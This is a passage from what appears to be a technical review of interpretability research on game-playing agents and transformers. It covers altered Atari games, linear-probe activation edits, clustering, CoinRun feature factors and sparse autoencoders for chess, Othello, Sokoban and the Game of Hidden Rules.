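The networks had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle, so hiding one might have made them fail just because the picture was unfamiliar, whatever they normally relied on. A less drastic test keeps both paddles visible but breaks the link between the opponent and the ball.

The console's memory holds the opponent's position in bytes 21 and 50, and *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to change the opponent's movement by changing byte 21. In the LazyEnemy variant, the software checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still until the agent has returned the ball, then moves normally.

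*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained on normal Pong do worse in this variant too. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the hidden-paddle result, because each object looks as it did in training and only the combination of positions is new.

Blüml and colleagues also tested whether the altered games were harder for people. More than 120 participants each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and a variant. Average scores rose from the original to the variant in 13 games, including Pong, and fell in two. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games. The comparison favours people somewhat because, unlike the agents, they could keep learning while they played.

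A drop in score does not always mean that an agent relied on a stand-in. In a variant of Amidar where the player's figure becomes a paint roller, DQN's score fell from 867 to 71, but its filters may have failed to detect the new figure. For Pong, a useful control would be to recolour the opponent's paddle while letting it follow the ball as usual. If the score did not drop, an unfamiliar appearance would be a less likely explanation for the other failures.

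Altering a game can show which objects an agent depends on, but not which activations carry information about those objects. To find that out, researchers change the activations directly.

### Three ways to edit a layer

Suppose a layer has two activations, where h₁ is the row of the ball and h₂ is the row of the opponent's paddle, both counted from the bottom. The network ignores h₁ and moves its own paddle up whenever h₂ is greater than that paddle's row. If the ball and the opponent's paddle are both in row 8 and the network's paddle is in row 6, the network moves its paddle up.

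A researcher who wants to know whether the network uses the ball's height first fits a probe with weights w. The researcher can then edit the activations h in one of three ways:

1. **Shift.** Change the probe's prediction by a chosen amount Δ: h′ = h + Δ × w / ‖w‖².
2. **Erase.** Replace the prediction ẑ with the average z̄ on every frame: h′ = h + (z̄ − ẑ) × w / ‖w‖².
3. **Swap.** Give the layer the value decoded from another frame: h′ = h + (ẑ_other − ẑ) × w / ‖w‖².

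The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h′ and compares the network's action with the appropriate action for the new value. For example, if the new value put the ball in row 4, a network that used the ball's height would move down.

The probe depends heavily on the frames used to fit it. In normal play h₁ and h₂ are almost always equal, so ridge regression splits the weight between them and the probe is 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. In a set of frames where the opponent often stands still, h₁ and h₂ differ more often, and the probe is just h₁. The table shows the edited activations for both probes. Erasing uses an average row of 5, and swapping uses a ball in row 3.

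| Edit | Probe from normal play | Action | Probe from separated frames | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 8) | Up | (8, 8) | Up |
| Shift the ball down 4 rows | (4, 4) | Down | (4, 8) | Up |
| Erase the ball's height | (5, 5) | Down | (5, 8) | Up |
| Swap in a ball from row 3 | (3, 3) | Down | (3, 8) | Up |

The first probe leads to the wrong conclusion all three times because its edits change the opponent's activation as well as the ball's. The network therefore responds exactly as if it used the ball. Intervening on the network does not solve the problem of correlated variables if the probe was trained on frames in which those variables were correlated.

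Each method also has its own limits. A large shift can push activations to values that never occur in play, where the network's response may not reflect its normal behavior. Swapping in activations from another frame avoids extreme values along the probe's direction. But swapping a whole layer of a feedforward network is uninformative, because every later layer then computes what it would have on the other frame. Erasing one direction may have no effect if the network also encodes the variable elsewhere, and any drop in performance may only reflect general damage to the network.

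For DQN's dense layer, the effect of a shift needs no experiment. The output layer takes weighted sums, so if u_up and u_down are the output weights for two actions and the shift has size α along the unit direction ŵ, the difference between the two action values changes by

α × (u_up − u_down) · ŵ

If this product is zero, the shift cannot affect the choice between "up" and "down", even if the probe decodes the variable accurately. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction typically has about 1/√512, or 4%, of the largest possible effect.

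Turner and colleagues (2023) made an early edit of this kind to a game-playing agent, a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Turner and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from the activations during play, the agent largely ignored the cheese. They also found 11 channels, or feature maps, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly steer the agent to other places by editing them. As in the Othello and Sokoban experiments, the edits changed the agent's behavior predictably.

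### Shifting the ball and paddle in IRIS

Zhang used the first method on the world model IRIS, in Breakout. The experiment shifted the activations of the sixth transformer layer along the directions found by the linear probes:

h′ = h + α × ŵ

IRIS outputs probabilities for the codes that make up the next frame. Zhang used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much these probabilities changed. It is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows the more they differ. The correlation between the size of the shift and the KL divergence was at least 0.96 for every variable. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle, about 16 times the 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations and suggests that it relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

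The changes were small. If IRIS had given two codes equal probability, a divergence of 0.033 would correspond to a shift to about 63% and 37%, and 0.002 to about 53% and 47%. By comparison, replacing the code for the part of the screen that shows the score and bricks gave a divergence of more than 1.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. The KL divergence is zero without a shift and can never be negative, so for small shifts it normally grows with the square of the shift in any direction that affects the output. Shifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would then produce divergences in the proportions 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which have a correlation of 0.96 with the shifts. A direction chosen at random could therefore give the same correlation as the ball's direction, and Zhang reports no shifts in random directions for comparison.

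The factor of 16 has a similar problem. Zhang gave each shift the same length in activation space, but a shift of length α changes the probe's prediction by α × ‖w‖. If the paddle probe's weight vector were four times as long as the ball probe's, the same α would move the decoded paddle four times as many pixels as the decoded ball. If the effect grows with the square of that distance, this alone would produce a factor of 16. The ball probe could instead have the longer weight vector, in which case IRIS would depend on the paddle even more than the figures suggest. Shifting both decoded positions by the same number of pixels would settle this.

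A more convincing experiment would also test random directions of equal length, to show how much any disturbance of that size changes the output, and would predict what should change. If a researcher shifts the decoded paddle 10 pixels to the right, IRIS should draw the next frame with the paddle 10 pixels further right and the ball where it was. The KL divergence measures only the amount of change, so a blurred or missing paddle would also count as a success.

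Random directions are a fairly weak comparison because most of them have little effect in a wide layer. A stronger one would be the direction of another decodable variable that should not affect the measured outcome.

### Agents whose correct action is known

Allchin used both a random direction and a predicted action. The agents steer *finite automata*, machines with a few states and a fixed rule for moving between them. At each step, a symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but not the machine's state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine finishes in an accepted state.

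In the simplest task, called parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the count so far is odd or even. An agent that knows the state wins for certain when it chooses the last symbol, and half the time when chance does. The best possible success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Random play wins half the time, which is 67% of the best possible rate.

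The machine's known rule determines the right action for each state. When the agent chooses the last symbol, it should choose 0 if the count is even. Allchin edited the agent's activations along the direction a linear probe found for the state. If the agent uses that representation, an edit from "even" to "odd" should make it choose 1. The table shows how often the edit produced the predicted action, as a range across agents.

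| Agents | Edit along the state's direction | Random direction of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agents that learned the state through an extra prediction task | 32–68% | 0–21% |
| Five agents trained only on reward, to make the sequence end in 101 | 4–47% | 4–7% |

The first group clearly used the decoded state. In the second group, all five agents had the same task and training method, but only three responded more to the edit than to a random one. Probing alone would not have revealed this difference. The other two agents might still use the state in a form that the probe's direction missed.

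Allchin also asked when reward leads an agent to represent the state. On the parity task, agents trained with A2C never did better than random play, even with five times the usual training, and the probe stayed at chance. On a task that required remainders after division by 3, the same extra training raised the agent from 51% to 95% of the best possible success rate, and the state became decodable. PPO did better than A2C on both tasks.

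In a larger test, Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new machines. In 103 of them, no symbol sent two states to the same next state, so none erased the effect of earlier symbols. Agents failed to develop a linearly decodable representation of the state on 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. The networks were capable of representing the states, because the same design learned them when trained on them directly.

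Allchin tentatively suggests that chance hides the effect of early choices. In parity, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent chose before that symbol. The state still depends on the earlier choice, but the reward gives the agent little reason to track it. In a task with remainders after division by 5, agents received an extra symbol that revealed the state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. They reached 90% of the best possible success rate, compared with about 50% without useful extra symbols.

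Successful shortcuts like the one in Pong were rare. Agents reached 85% of the best possible rate on only 2 of the 106 machines where the probe failed. The Pong shortcut existed because another object on the screen followed the ball, and most of these machines had no such substitute for the hidden state.

### Beliefs that language models fail to act on

A network can also represent a useful variable but use it poorly. Sobotka and colleagues found this in language models that played repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In each round, both players chose A or B, and a table in the prompt gave the payoffs. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations to estimate how often the opponent chose each action, and called this estimate the model's *internal belief*.

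A belief about the opponent's move implies a best action. Suppose the decoded belief is that the opponent plays A 80% of the time and B 20%. If choosing A earns 2 points against A and 9 against B, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. If choosing B earns 6 points against A and 3 against B, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, so the model should choose B. A model that chooses B only 60% of the time has an expected payoff of 4.6.

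Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' own play with the best action according to the decoded belief. Choosing that action would have earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. The model's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice.

The failure is less specific to beliefs than the 95% figure makes it look. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs, since its estimate of the opponent doesn't affect which action is best. The models were also biased towards the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", and a much lower one when it was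 labelled "B".

To test for a causal link, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations to shift the decoded belief towards a different opponent strategy. They compared the result with how the model played when the opponent really had that strategy. The edit moved the model's choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In a version of poker, the edit did no better than chance on one model, gpt-oss-20B.

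The belief therefore influences the action only weakly. Sobotka and colleagues leave open whether the models are poor at turning an accurate belief into action or choose using a richer representation, of which the probe's direction is only one part. The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated in words, so the evidence for a gap between belief and action does not come only from probes. In GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap between stated belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

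## Features found without a list of variables

A probe can find only variables that the researcher thought to label. Researchers can also start from the network, look for groups of states or patterns of activation, and name them afterwards. This can reveal features that nobody had listed as game variables, although the names still depend on what a person recognises.

### Maps of states, coloured afterwards

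Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the last hidden layer of DQNs playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and plotted 120,000 states with t-SNE. They coloured the map by value, as Mnih and colleagues had done, and also by features they extracted from the frames, such as the positions of the player and enemies.

In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and they differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the tunnel was finished, the agent moved to other clusters, which differed mainly in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. One cluster, which matched nothing on the researchers' list, came from an emulator bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like the other tunnel states. A researcher who didn't know about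 the bug would not have made a label for it.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver. But having a diver did not raise the network's value estimates, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It never collected more than two, although the reward for rescuing divers requires six. The label "has a diver" fits the cluster, but the network had not learned to connect divers with a reward, as a human player would.

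Zahavy and colleagues also let an algorithm find the clusters, using each state's two map coordinates and its value. The usual method, k-means, assigns a state to the cluster with the nearest centre. Their version also takes in the w states before and after it:

cluster of state t = the i that minimises Σ ‖x_s − μ_i‖², for s from t − w to t + w

where x_s holds the coordinates of state s and μ_i is the centre of cluster i. Suppose three successive states have the values 1, 6 and 2 on a single coordinate, and the centres are 0 and 10. The middle state alone is closer to 10. With w = 1, the sums are 41 for the first centre and 161 for the second, so it joins the first. In Breakout, the algorithm found most of the structure that the researchers had found by hand. The smoothing has a cost, because it can absorb a brief but distinctive event into the play around it.

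### What makes a single unit active

Clusters show which states have similar activations, but not what any one unit responds to. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides networks trained with several methods on 55 games, along with tools for examining their units. One tool plays a video of all the activations next to the game. Another finds the screens on which a filter responds most strongly and cuts out the patches responsible.

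Using the film, they found a unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest that seemed to detect submarines. The patch finder confirmed that the unit responded most strongly to submarines. They found no such unit in networks trained by evolutionary methods, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Activity in those networks seemed to be spread over more units. In some networks, first-layer filters responded to the edges of the screen, which could give later layers fixed points for locating objects.

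Looking only at the patches that activate a unit most strongly can make it seem more specialised than it is. If a unit's activation is 10 for submarines and 8 for sharks, those patches may all show submarines, and someone would call it a submarine detector without noticing that it also responds to sharks.

Such and colleagues also synthesised inputs by adjusting an image's pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible. The image for one output unit of a Rainbow network contained recognisable submarines and the seabed, but the images for DQN's outputs in the same game were not interpretable.

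### Objects in a CoinRun network

Researchers can also look for combinations of feature maps that matter to the network's output. One team did this with a PPO agent for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The team analysed the third of the network's five convolutional layers.

They first calculated how much each activation contributed to the estimated value of the state, V. Their method, *integrated gradients*, raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and tracks how sensitive V is to each one:

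contribution of unit i = a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂V(αa)/∂a_i dα

Here a is the list of actual activations, and α runs from 0 to 1. The contributions add up to the difference between V at a and V with every activation at zero. For example, if V = a₁a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, each unit contributes 3, for a total of 6, which is the value of V.

The team then applied *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. Each row of the large table held either the positive or the negative contributions at one place on one screen, with one column per feature map. The method produced a few factors, each a weighted combination of feature maps, and the team named each one by looking at the screens where it was strongest. One factor responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left. Another responded to anything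 moving right, whether an enemy or the agent.

The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the network, which had no memory, steered the agent too far towards the buzzsaw. In other cases, the network misread an object without affecting the agent's behaviour. In one frame, it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In another, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%.

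To test the names given to the factors, the team changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored a factor's direction, which is equivalent to erasing that direction from the activations at every screen position. The table shows how often each type of object caused each network to fail over 10,000 levels.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
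| Buzzsaw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The damage occurred mostly where the names predicted, which is much better evidence than a set of matching pictures. But the edited network must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw factor. When the team instead made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original network failed because of them in 32.20% of levels.

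The team found that features were interpretable only when the agent had trained on many levels. They proposed that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction when training is varied enough at that level. For example, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the network's third layer detects objects. A network trained on few levels can memorise their layouts instead. To test the proposal, the team trained two networks on each number of levels, and two researchers rated the factors for interpretability. The table gives averages.

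| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Factors rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the factors interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The team considers the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, agents trained on Atari games with a few fixed layouts should have fewer interpretable features than agents trained on CoinRun.

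### How a sparse autoencoder works

A handful of factors cannot describe a layer that represents more features than it has units. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a much larger set of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations from only a few of them. In the standard version,

f = max(0, W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the list of activations, f the strengths of the features and ĥ the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction and has length 1. The researcher trains the weights W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to reduce the average of

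‖h − ĥ‖ + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The three rare events A, B and C from the superposition example show why the second term is needed. Their directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A happens, the activations are (1, 0). Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce them exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first set, in which only A's feature is active.

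No labels enter the training. They come in afterwards, when someone works out what each feature responds to.

### Chess and Othello as an answer key

An autoencoder is hard to judge when nobody knows which features it should find. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used transformers trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games, where the expected features can be defined from the board. They defined one yes-or-no property for each type of piece on each square, which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 in Othello.

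They trained more than 500 autoencoders per game and scored them in two ways. To measure *coverage*, they found the single feature that best predicted each property and averaged those features' F1 scores. To measure *reconstruction*, they first selected the features that indicated a property with at least 95% precision. They then predicted that property whenever any of its selected features was active, and computed F1 for the whole board in new games.

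Suppose a knight is on a certain square in 100 positions. One feature detects 40 of them and another detects 50 different ones, without false alarms. Their separate F1 scores are 0.57 and 0.67, so coverage for this property is 0.67. Together they find 90 positions, for an F1 of 0.95. The best results were:

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
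|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for the untrained transformers show that the features depend on what the transformers learned. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the autoencoders often split a square's contents among several features, perhaps according to how the surrounding pieces are arranged. The linear probes did better on both measures, so the autoencoders missed some information in the layer.

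Some features captured relations that a list of pieces and squares would leave out. One was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces were. The features also typically represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so the autoencoders separated that player's pieces from the opponent's without labels. But many other features reflected only surface details, such as particular symbols in the move list.

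### When the network's own channels are clearer

An autoencoder adds little if a network's units already have clear meanings. Taufeeque and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 32 activations at each square in their Sokoban agent. The autoencoders found features for targets, boxes still to be placed and the agent's next move, but single channels already encoded all of these. For the four move directions, the autoencoder's F1 scores (out of 100) averaged 5.9 points lower than the channels' scores. For "left", the channel scored 85.1, a linear probe 85.0 and the autoencoder 76.2.

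The autoencoder separated some meanings that shared a channel. One channel was positive for targets and boxes still to be matched and negative for solved targets, while the autoencoder had a feature for each. These features had slightly lower F1 scores (90.7 and 91.6) than the two directions of the channel (92.8 and 93.0).

This agent receives an image in which each square of the board is a single coloured pixel. Its network never has to recognise a shape, so the result may not carry over to Atari, where a network has to recognise objects made of many pixels.

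### A strategy as a feature

Some features represent what an agent is doing rather than what is on the board. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a transformer agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to put objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The correct bucket for each shape depends on which of two hidden rules is in force, and no shape has the same bucket under both. A circle, for example, belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent learned to try one rule and switch to the other if the game rejected the move.

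One feature was active at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. The feature therefore corresponded to the agent testing one rule before it had evidence of which rule applied. A researcher probing for shapes and buckets might not have looked for it.

The autoencoder was not entirely free of guidance, because its training loss included a third term:

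‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ f_i + 0.1 × ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a linear prediction of those scores from the features. The last term rewards features that help predict the agent's choice, including its choice of bucket, so it is less surprising that the autoencoder found bucket features.

For each concept, Tan and colleagues selected the features whose activity correctly indicated it at least 80% of the time. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all those involving a given bucket. But false alarms add up across features. When any selected bucket feature was active, the bucket was correct only 51.3% of the time. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time if the buckets are equally common. For example, if five features share the same 8 correct cases and each has 2 false alarms of its own,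 each feature is right 80% of the time, but the group has 8 correct cases and 10 false alarms.

### How much remains without a name

The commenters on Sotala's 2015 post expected DQN's concepts to be alien. Predicting a network's activations from a list of variables gives one estimate of how much the list leaves out. In the three DINOv3 image networks that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, 12 coordinates explained 17–26% of the variation in the activations. The rest could reflect alien concepts, but it could also reflect the background, familiar objects missing from the list, or nonlinear functions of the same coordinates.

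Autoencoders account for more of a layer's activations, but not all of their features have been named. Taufeeque and colleagues kept only autoencoders that explained over 90% of the variance, and that figure includes the unnamed features. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, since a small change in activations can change the network's move.

Karvonen and colleagues used a measure that comes closer to what matters for the network's output. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated

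loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L is the transformer's error in predicting the next symbol and L_zero is its error when the layer is set to zero. If the error is 1.0 originally, 1.2 with the reconstruction and 3.0 with zeros, the reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss. A researcher could repeat this using only the features that have names. If the figure dropped to 60%, the unnamed features would account for the other 30 points. For a game-playing agent, the average score could replace the prediction error.

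People may be able to learn a feature that has no name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looks for concepts in AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and for ways to teach them to people. Teaching can test whether people can learn a concept without anyone having to name it. Players could solve a set of positions, study the network's choices in other positions where the concept applies, and then solve a fresh set. A second group should study positions chosen without regard to the concept, because practice alone can improve scores. If only the first group improved on new positions that require the concept, its players would have learned something from the network that they had no name for.
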